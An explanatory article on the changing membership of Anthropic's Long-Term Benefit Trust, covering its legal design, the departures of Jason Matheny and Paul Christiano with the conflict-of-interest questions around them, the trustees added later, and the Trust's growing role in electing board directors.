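# Changes to the Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2024

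## The Trust and its first five trustees, September 2023

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of the board of directors of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023 and named its first five trustees. Jason Matheny left that December and Paul Christiano left in April 2024, so three trustees remained.

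The trustees have power over who sits on Anthropic's board. They do not run the company or vote on which models it builds or sells. How much a change of trustee matters depends on how much their power over the board lets them influence the company.

### From the Trust to the company

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who choose and oversee the chief executive. Stockholders can also remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it argued that all these mechanisms push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves to some degree by negotiating prices and terms. The general public has no contract with an AI company, but the technology may harm the public by threatening national security or disrupting the economy, and it may also bring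 large health benefits. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects of this kind on third parties, which economists call externalities.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the mission. The legal form also makes it harder for stockholders to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit. Israel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate", which sounds weaker than the S-1's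 "required to balance". The two descriptions are compatible if directors must consider every interest but may decide how much weight to give each one.

Anthropic amended its charter at the close of its Series C investment round to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock gives the Trust the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, starting with one of five and increasing in stages to a majority. Other stockholders elect the rest, and the same amendment gave Series C and later investors a board seat.

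Class T stock is valuable only for its votes. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, described the stock's economic rights as "limited" and its financial claim as very small. By the time of the S-1, it had neither. An outsider can learn nothing from the number of shares the Trust holds. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, Anthropic consolidated the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one in September 2026.

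Israel described to Time a tension between releasing the best model early, which has commercial benefits, and testing it for longer, which gives more confidence that a launch is safe. If Anthropic's safety researchers wanted another month to test a new model while a competitor was about to launch, the trustees would not decide the launch date. Management would decide under the board's oversight, and the trustees' influence would come from their power to appoint and remove board members. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. It hoped that accountability to the Trust would give the company's leaders a reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market.

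Trustees and directors do different jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, is a trustee and has no seat on the board. Directors elected by the Trust owe legal duties to Anthropic's stockholders, like the other directors. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, partly because of the directors' duties to stockholders. Time also concluded that if the Trust's directors face much the same incentives as the rest of the board, the Trust's influence on the company is limited.

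The trustees have a few powers of their own. Morley and colleagues report that they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, although the company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. As loops reads the 2026 charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

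Accounts differ on whether the Trust can veto decisions or only receives notice of them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. The 2023 documents mention only notice. loops presumes that the notice is meant to let the Trust act through the directors it elects. On that reading, the Trust could stop a decision only if its directors had the votes and agreed to use them.

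### A trust without beneficiaries

The Trust's legal form is also unusual. In most trusts, trustees look after property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic set up a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows and which serves an aim instead of a person. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic balances stockholders' returns with its public benefit purpose and the interests of those it affects, which is also the company's own aim.

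Because the Trust has no beneficiary who can complain, the Trust Agreement, the legal document that governs it, gives others the right to hold the trustees to their obligations. Those others are the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not list members of the public, whom the Trust is supposed to protect, among those with this right. The public also cannot sue the directors for neglecting the mission. Its protection therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the five trustees, which is the main reason it matters who they are.

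The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into its first major investment documents in 2021, the year it was founded. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to rework the legal structure and look for members. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised on the early design, told Time that to his knowledge nobody had tried exactly this before. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and was not ready to recommend it to others. It also included a provision that allows a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

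### Who may serve, and who chooses

The Trust has five voting seats. A Delaware trust institution holds a sixth, administrative post, which has narrow powers and exists to keep the Trust under Delaware law. "Trustee" normally means someone who holds one of the five voting seats.

Trustees must be financially disinterested. Anthropic explained in July 2026 that they hold no equity, take no share of the profits and receive pay only for their time and service. The rule follows from the Trust's purpose, which the critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes as being able to act against the interests of "massively incentivized stakeholders". A trustee with Anthropic shares would be one of those stakeholders.

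Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues explain the short term as a form of accountability, since it makes the trustees reconsider one another often. The first five trustees all had demanding jobs elsewhere, and if their terms ended together, the Trust would have to renew or replace all five every year, at some risk of losing the group's accumulated knowledge all at once. Neither the announcement nor the lawyers' account mentions staggered terms, a deadline for filling an empty seat, or a minimum number of trustees the Trust needs in order to act.

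The rule for choosing trustees changed after the first group. Anthropic says its board chose the initial five after a year-long search and interview process, while Time reported that Anthropic's executives picked them. Both accounts may refer to the same people, because the chief executive also sits on the board. The lawyers write only that "the company" made the choice. In all three versions, Anthropic selected the first members of the body meant to hold its directors to account.

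After that, the trustees elect their own successors. Morley and colleagues compare this to a hospital board whose members appoint the next members. They add that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, a condition the founding announcement leaves out. Anthropic has since acknowledged this publicly, for example in a June 2025 statement that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

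On the published terms, the trustees had to consult the company before each election, but they could elect a candidate over the chief executive's objections. The company's view may still carry more weight because the trustees also depend on it for information. Morley and colleagues present the arrangement as a deliberate mix of independence and "a close working relationship". They were Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is good evidence of what the terms were but weaker evidence that the mix was right.

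The first replacements mattered more than an ordinary change of personnel because Anthropic had picked all five founding trustees. The first vacancy would give the trustees their first chance to choose a new member themselves.

### The five founders

Anthropic said the trustees as a group had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Time listed the same fields except public policy. Anthropic did not say which trustees had expertise in which fields, but most are easy to match from the posts they held in September 2023.

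Jason Matheny was chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on defence and other policy. He was the obvious source of national security expertise. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the trustees, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

The other three ran charitable organisations. Kanika Bahl was chief executive and president of Evidence Action, a nonprofit that works in developing countries, and Neil Buddy Shah was chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in poorer countries. Both fit under social enterprise. Zach Robinson is harder to categorise. He was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed projects of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to do the most good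 with their money and time. Many people in that movement worry about catastrophic risk from AI, but his job was managing a nonprofit.

Judging by these posts, the group had one specialist in national security, one in technical AI safety, and more depth in running charities. If either specialist left, the remaining trustees could still vote on directors, but they would have to get that expertise from outside or from Anthropic's own staff. The loss of the only AI safety researcher would be harder to make up for, because the Trust was supposed to care about whether the company tests its models for catastrophic risk.

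### Neil Buddy Shah as chair

Shah was chair from the start and throughout the Trust's first year. Anthropic's founding announcement lists him as "Chair" among the initial trustees, so he did not get the post because Matheny and Christiano left. Anthropic was still quoting him as chair in June 2025, in its January 2026 announcement of a new trustee, and in July 2026.

In 2023 he led a large global health nonprofit and worked outside both AI research and investment. As chair, he has been the Trust's public voice, and Anthropic's press releases usually quote him when the Trust elects a director or a new trustee joins. In the announcement of one new director, for example, he described the Trust's role as appointing people who will make sure the company "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission".

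What a chair could do beyond speaking for the group was not public in 2023 or 2024. The announcement gives Shah the title and nothing more, and Morley and colleagues do not mention a chair at all. The gap had some practical importance. Five trustees cannot split evenly if all of them vote, but four can, and the Trust had four trustees between Matheny's departure and Christiano's. Outsiders had no means of knowing whether Shah would have had a casting vote. (Anthropic's charter, as loops described it in 2026, lets the chief executive break a tie among the directors, but that rule is for the board.)

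Such a rule would naturally be in the Trust Agreement, which stayed unpublished for three years, so anyone judging the first two departures at the time had to do so without it. On October 7, 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to release the agreement, and noted that it might contain further rules on choosing trustees. A separate Voting Agreement, also unpublished then, might bind the Trust in its choice of directors. Two weeks later, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the 33 exhibits.

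## Two trustees leave, December 2023 to April 2024

Jason Matheny resigned from the Trust in December 2023, three months after Anthropic announced the Trust, and remained chief executive of RAND. Anthropic later said on its website that he had left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a US government job testing the kind of AI models that Anthropic builds.

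### Matheny and the executive order

RAND advised the US government on AI in 2023. On September 19, the day Anthropic announced the Trust, RAND official Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six policy recommendations on AI. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI. Section 4 required companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" (powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security) to tell the government about their training of such models and share the results of safety tests. Anthropic was likely one of these companies.

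Suppose an agency asked RAND how detailed the safety reports should be. Strict rules would take up Anthropic staff time and expose more of its work, but they might also help Anthropic if smaller rivals found them harder to meet. Matheny would be running RAND while helping to choose the directors of a company affected by its advice. He held no Anthropic shares, so he stood to gain no money either way. But even with the Trust's ban on financial interests, a rival could ask whether RAND's advice favoured Anthropic, and an Anthropic stockholder could ask whether Matheny was choosing directors with RAND's government clients in mind.

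How much of the order RAND wrote is disputed. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported on RAND's role in mid-December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz summarised that report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's summary, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duties. Cruz also wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting.

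RAND described a smaller role. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz called this an attempt to minimise RAND's work. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes another part of Hiday's reply, in which he said that RAND exists to do research on important topics and then share it. Hiday did not deny in either statement that RAND contributed, so the disagreement is mostly about how much.

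Cruz is a hostile source. In his letter, he accuses the Biden administration of using AI rules to censor Americans and treats RAND as an accomplice. He also argues that the order contains all six of Alstott's recommendations, but this is weaker evidence than the drafts, since the White House could have taken the same ideas from other people. Even RAND's modest account is enough for the question of Matheny's conflict, because an organisation he ran had advised the government on an order that regulated companies like Anthropic, and he was an Anthropic trustee when Biden signed it.

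Anthropic's explanation doesn't account for the timing. Matheny already ran RAND when Anthropic's board picked him, and advising the government is much of what RAND does, so the board could have foreseen the problem in September. The only change by December may have been the order, which tied a general worry to a specific set of rules and meant RAND could expect more work on how agencies applied them.

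### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Politico also reported on RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, made two gifts to RAND in 2023, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first was $5.5 million in April. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, he used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. The second was $10.5 million in October. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* lists the same programme and fund among the uses of this gift, along with RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

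Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended both gifts. He was also a director of Anthropic at the time. He left the board in May 2024 to focus on his work at the foundation, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

Muehlhauser, one of Anthropic's directors, had recommended that a foundation give $16 million to RAND, which was run by Matheny, one of the trustees, and let Matheny decide how to spend it. The trustees' job is to hold directors to account. Anthropic says its board chose the first trustees, so Muehlhauser may also have had a say in picking Matheny. Neither grant notice suggests that Matheny gained personally from the money, but a trustee might find it awkward to vote against a director who had helped to fund his organisation, or against that director's allies.

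Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Open Philanthropy had also supplied nearly all the funding for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank Matheny founded, giving it $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

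Bordelon described the effect of this money in an interview with Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter. He worried more about Matheny and Alstott's links to effective altruism, a movement he associated with the leading AI companies, than about their move straight from White House jobs to a think tank close to the government. He did not think that move especially unusual. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often asks only that researchers work on a certain subject. But its grants are large enough that few organisations can refuse them, and in his view think tanks had begun to repeat one another about catastrophic risk. Some RAND employees shared his concern, and Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting at which they raised it.

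RAND maintained that the foundation's money did not influence the substance of its recommendations. This is hard to test from outside because, as the Washington Examiner points out, donors often give to people who already agree with them. The foundation said Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. If he would have given the government the same advice without the money, the gifts amplified his views without changing them.

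Anthropic's note mentions RAND's policy initiatives but not the gifts. Matheny's resignation from the Trust dealt with the problem of the policy initiatives and spared him the awkwardness of overseeing Muehlhauser. The funding continued. Open Philanthropy lists two more gifts to RAND in 2024, of $5 million and $2.5 million, again for Matheny to spend as he chose.

Matheny resigned in the same month that Politico published its story, but no public evidence shows that the story caused his resignation. Anthropic has given only the month, so he may have resigned before the story appeared in mid-December. He could also have decided to leave once Biden signed the order, six weeks before the story. The story's subject matches Anthropic's stated reason for his departure, which suggests a link, but the same facts about RAND would explain both.

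After the story, the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the order had told to work out how to test AI models for safety. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that the committee was concerned about how research from groups like RAND might influence that work. NIST also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which hired Christiano four months later.

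### Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano the institute's Head of AI Safety on April 16, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). He was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, focusing on abilities that could threaten national security, and advise on how to reduce the risks those tests revealed.

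According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he had run the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He had also started a project to test companies' models from outside, which became part of the nonprofit METR. The announcement's biography of him covers his work at OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center but not his seat on Anthropic's Trust.

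Three federal rules are relevant to whether he could have kept that seat. No public source shows which of them he or the department's ethics officials applied, so what follows is inferred from the rules and his job at the department.

The harshest rule is a criminal statute in the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), which bars a federal official from taking a substantial part in a matter if an organisation he serves as a trustee has a financial interest in it. The statute would usually apply to someone who tests a company's product for the government while serving on the company's board. Christiano's case is less clear because he served the Trust, not Anthropic itself, and the Trust's Anthropic stock carried only a very small financial claim. The statute also lets the government excuse an interest too small to affect the official's integrity, so he might have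 had an argument for being excused.

He would have had more trouble with the rule on impartiality. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) requires officials to stay out of a matter if someone close to them is a party to it and a reasonable person would doubt their fairness, unless their agency makes an exception. The rule covers any organisation in which the official takes an active part, even without a financial interest. It also has a catch-all for circumstances it does not list, so the legal separation between the Trust and Anthropic would not have helped much. According to one of its examples, a reasonable person would probably question the impartiality of an official whose office tests a new jet engine made by a division that his lifelong best friend runs. An official who had helped to elect the manufacturer's directors would surely raise at least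 as much doubt.

An official can often solve such a problem by stepping aside from the one case. The third rule limits that solution. As the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets it out, officials may not keep an outside role if it would force them to step aside from matters so central to their job that they could no longer do it properly. In one example, a biochemist at the Environmental Protection Agency advises businesses on handling hazardous materials and wants a post writing the rules on the same subject. The biochemist would have to give up the business. In another, a tax official volunteers for a group that finds homes for stray animals. The official must stay out of the decision on that group's tax status but may go on volunteering, because one application is a tiny part of the work. (The government reworded this rule in May 2024, a month after Christiano's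 appointment, but an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations applies the same test.)

Christiano's position would have been much closer to the biochemist's. Anthropic was one of the few companies building frontier models. On August 29, 2024, the institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their release, and planned to suggest safety improvements. If Christiano had still been a trustee and had recused himself from everything to do with Anthropic, he could not have worked on one of the two agreements.

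The agreement with OpenAI would also have been a problem, because OpenAI would have been giving its unreleased models to an office whose head of safety had a duty to its main competitor. If the institute had found a dangerous flaw in a Claude model, Christiano might have recommended a fix as an official, then voted as a trustee on whether to keep the directors who had refused it. Anthropic could hardly have treated his advice as ordinary technical feedback, and other companies would have had reason to doubt that he treated everyone alike, though some people might welcome a safety expert with that much leverage.

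Christiano's resignation did not immediately settle the question of impartiality, because the rule also covers organisations that an official has served as a trustee within the past year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) shows that this provision predates his appointment. The one-year period ran until about April 2025, and the institute signed its agreement with Anthropic four months into it. Christiano may have stepped aside from that agreement, or the department may have authorised him to take part. The department could also have decided that serving on the Trust did not count as serving Anthropic. Neither the notice of his appointment nor NIST's announcement of the agreement discusses the question.

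Christiano and Anthropic give slightly different accounts of when he left. Christiano told Time by email that he had resigned before taking the government post. According to Anthropic's note, he stepped down in April 2024 to take it. Both are true if he resigned in the first half of April. The difference matters only because holding both roles at once would have raised all the problems above, and by his account he never did.

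### How the public found out

Anthropic does not appear to have announced either resignation when it happened. It had named the five trustees in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in September 2023, and for months that list was the natural place to look them up. The list was still accurate after two of them left, because it described them as the "initial Trustees", but readers could not learn from it that anyone had left.

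Anthropic had a good opportunity to correct the public account of the Trust's membership in late May 2024, when it announced that the Trust had elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board. He was the first director the Trust had chosen. The announcement quotes Neil Buddy Shah as the Trust's chair and reports that Muehlhauser was leaving the board, but it does not mention that two of the five trustees had also left the Trust.

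Time first reported Christiano's exit around May 30, in a long article on Anthropic's governance. Two short sentences in brackets said that he had left and that his seat was still empty. Just before them, the article listed Matheny among the people Anthropic had originally picked, without mentioning that he had left five months earlier. It later referred to the Trust's "five members".

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had just published a critique of how little Anthropic had disclosed about the Trust, inferred from the article that the other four trustees were still in place. He then corrected himself, writing that Matheny had left months before over a potential conflict of interest or the appearance of one. Although Stein-Perlman followed the Trust closely, he had missed the resignation for about five months. By May 31 he had recorded that both seats were empty, and he complained that Anthropic had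 not made this known. One of his readers had wondered whether Christiano's new job required him to leave the Trust.

In a later note, Anthropic gave the month of and reason for each resignation, and said that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The note's exact date is unclear. Stein-Perlman spotted it along with a new list of Anthropic's directors and trustees, which included Kreps and only three trustees. It must therefore date from between late May 2024, when Kreps joined, and June 2025, when Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine as a new trustee. The note was probably not yet up when Stein-Perlman complained on May 31. He welcomed the new list because a page that Anthropic kept up to date would show future changes sooner than a dated announcement.

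A page of that kind lists the current trustees and keeps no record of former ones. By 2026, Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* listed the current directors and trustees and did not mention Matheny or Christiano.

People continued to be misled by the old list of trustees. On September 13, 2024, Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Trust, to show that RAND had ties to AI companies. His footnote cited the September 2023 announcement, but Matheny had left nine months before the letter, and the Trust now had three members.

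The footnotes also show how the mistake could have happened. Cruz's staff relied on a year-old press release for the Trust, though for Matheny's seat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service they cited a page they had visited on the day of the letter. They could have checked more carefully, since Time had reported Christiano's exit in May, which meant the Trust could not still have five members unless someone had replaced him. But Anthropic had not announced Matheny's departure.

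The error weakened one of Cruz's examples but not his main complaint. Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order, so Cruz could have made the same point about RAND's part in drafting it by saying that Matheny had been a trustee at the time. Cruz had also given RAND until September 27 to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order. Those requests did not depend on who was on the Trust in 2024.

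The Information, a technology news site, made the same mistake much later. Its chart of Anthropic's leadership includes directors who joined in 2026 but still shows Matheny and Christiano as trustees, with the job titles they held in 2023.

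## The vacant seats and who filled them, 2024 to 2026

By the end of April 2024, the Trust had three trustees. Anthropic announced a fourth in June 2025, and the number has since varied between three and four as trustees have joined and left. No public record shows five people serving at once after Matheny left in December 2023.

| Date | Change | Reason or background | Trustees serving |
|---|---|---|---|
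| September 2023 | Anthropic announces Shah, Matheny, Christiano, Bahl and Robinson | Founding group | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Possible conflict with RAND's policy work | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | Job at the US AI Safety Institute | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | National security | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | Law and international affairs; end of terms | 3 |
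| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | Economics | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | Job as an Anthropic executive | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | Science | 4 |

Anthropic did not list the remaining trustees when Bahl and Robinson left, but there were almost certainly three, because when Bernanke joined that July, Anthropic named his fellow trustees as Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. If nothing has changed since Stubbs joined, the Trust has had three trustees for about 22 of the 36 months since Matheny's resignation, and four for the other 14.

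### Eighteen months to the first new trustee

Anthropic had said that the trustees would replace Matheny and Christiano "in due course". Fontaine, the first new trustee, joined about eighteen months after Matheny left and fourteen months after Christiano left. Someone elected right after Matheny resigned could have served a full one-year term and come up for re-election before Fontaine joined.

The trustees broke no published rule by waiting, but they took a year and a half to add one person. Anthropic's board had found all five founding trustees in a year.

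Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. He looks like a replacement for Matheny, whose background is similar, though Anthropic did not mention Matheny or an empty seat when it announced him.

Fontaine was also the first member the trustees chose themselves, and Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees in place to elect him. In his statement, he mentioned conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team", so Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, had both spoken to him before Anthropic announced his appointment.

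### Four changes in 2026

On January 21, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar was joining the Trust and that Bahl and Robinson "have concluded their terms". Their departure left Shah as the only founding trustee still serving. Anthropic did not say whether Bahl and Robinson had wanted to stay or whether their colleagues had declined to re-elect them. Both departing trustees praised the company's leaders.

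A reader of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had asked whether trustees could serve more than one term. Bahl and Robinson had served for at least two years and four months when they left, so either the Trust had renewed their one-year terms or they had stayed on after the terms ran out. They left in January, which is not an anniversary of the September announcement, so outsiders cannot use the announcement date to predict when a trustee's term will end.

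Cuéllar was a former justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He had also co-led California's working group on frontier AI models. Anthropic said in January that he would leave Carnegie in July for two posts at Stanford University. Instead, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer on August 4, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). He had been a trustee for six and a half months. Trustees must be independent of the company's management, so he could not have kept the seat as an executive.

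Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks and financial crises, had joined a few weeks earlier. Anthropic said he would also contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy. According to 杨's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*, the company planned to add one more trustee after him. That would have brought the Trust back to five, but Cuéllar left before that happened.

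After his exit, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, saw only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke on the list that August and asked whether the Trust was still meant to have five members or a supermajority of investors had changed its size. The question was fair, since stockholders can rewrite the Trust's rules, but the evidence suggests that the size had not changed. In July, Anthropic had been planning for a fifth trustee, and in October Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that Stubbs was filling "one of two open seats".

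Stubbs is known for helping to discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had also been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped to secure access to AI models, including Claude. The faculty's dean announced on October 1 that Stubbs was leaving that role, and Anthropic announced his appointment to the Trust on October 21. He stayed on the faculty's generative AI committee.

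The trustees filled vacancies faster in 2026 than before. Bernanke joined within six months of the January departures, and Stubbs joined eleven weeks after Cuéllar left. Anthropic was by then preparing to go public, and Kahn describes growing scrutiny of the Trust as the sale approached, which may have made empty seats more awkward. But Stubbs may have been the extra trustee the company was already planning for in July, in which case the search for him began before Cuéllar left. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists no further trustee between the S-1 filing on October 26 and November 10, 2026.

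### Which seat is still empty

In its announcements, Anthropic did not say which empty seat Fontaine, Cuéllar or Bernanke filled, and Kahn does not say whose seat Stubbs took. How long each vacancy lasted therefore depends on how one pairs the new Trustees with those who left.

If each newcomer took the seat that had been empty longest, Fontaine followed Matheny after 18 months, Cuéllar followed Christiano after 21 months, and Bernanke and Stubbs followed Bahl and Robinson. Christiano's old seat would then be empty again, because Cuéllar left it in August. If Cuéllar and Bernanke instead replaced Bahl and Robinson, Christiano's seat stayed empty for 30 months, until Stubbs arrived.

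Nothing in the published terms gives one voting seat different powers from another, so the pairing probably has no practical effect. The total number of trustees is a better measure of the gap because it doesn't depend on the pairing.

### More directors to elect

While the Trust was short of trustees, its power over Anthropic's board was growing. Time reported in May 2024 that the Trust could elect one of the five directors, and that the number would rise to two in July and three in November. Anthropic had already passed the fundraising milestones that triggered the increases.

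The charter also set a deadline for the last increase, which was May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader quoted the clause in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Eight months before November 2024 is March 2024, so the board had probably made that finding by then. Matheny had already left and Christiano was about to. When the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, it had three trustees, so two of them could have exercised that right if they decided by simple majority.

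Anthropic had also given the trustees work under its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. Comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quote Anthropic's commitments to share the results of its model evaluations promptly with the board and the Trust, and to have a designated member of staff report to both every quarter on how well the company was following the policy.

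The Trust was slow to use its power over the board. After Kreps's election in May 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote that the Trust had been due to elect a fifth director and later to replace both Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei. Muehlhauser left as Kreps joined, so the board stayed at four members. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had rushed the announcement in response to Stein-Perlman's critique, but he thought the timing was more likely a coincidence or the result of pressure inside the company.

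The Trust gained the right to appoint a second director in July 2024. About ten months later, in May 2025, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder and chairman of Netflix, who had also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. Shah cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity.

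Anthropic first announced a majority of Trust-appointed directors in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. By Time's account, the Trust could have elected a majority seventeen months earlier. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan joined the board when the Trust had only three trustees, although the trustees may have voted on Kreps before Christiano left.

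### The disputed majority

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic wrote that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board." It named all seven directors: Narasimhan, Kreps, Hastings, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Chris Liddell. A majority requires at least four, but Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with choosing only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, and it did not identify a fourth.

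One candidate is Liddell, who joined in February 2026. The announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust, unlike those for Kreps and Hastings. Kingston first concluded that the Trust must have chosen him. Stein-Perlman guessed that Anthropic was instead counting Daniela Amodei. Another commenter recalled that she had originally held a seat controlled by ordinary stockholders, and said that control of the seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 but the Trust never replaced her. Kingston found this more likely and corrected his comment, but his tally of the board still lists her among the directors elected by stockholders.

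In October, loops argued by elimination that Liddell holds one of the Trust's seats. By loops's count, ordinary stockholders elect two directors (Dario and Daniela Amodei), holders of voting preferred shares elect one (Razavi), and the Trust elects four. But the argument works only if Daniela Amodei's seat belongs to the ordinary stockholders, which is disputed.

The order in which the directors joined gives another way to test the two explanations.

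| After this change | Directors serving | Trust's directors, if Liddell counts | Trust's directors, if Daniela Amodei counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings joins, May 2025 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Liddell joins, February 2026 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Narasimhan joins, April 2026 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Kreps leaves, May 2026 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic's announcement that Narasimhan's appointment created a majority is true only if the company counted exactly one of the two directors toward the Trust's total. If it counted both, the Trust already had a majority, with four of six directors, before he joined. If it counted neither, the Trust had only three of seven after he joined.

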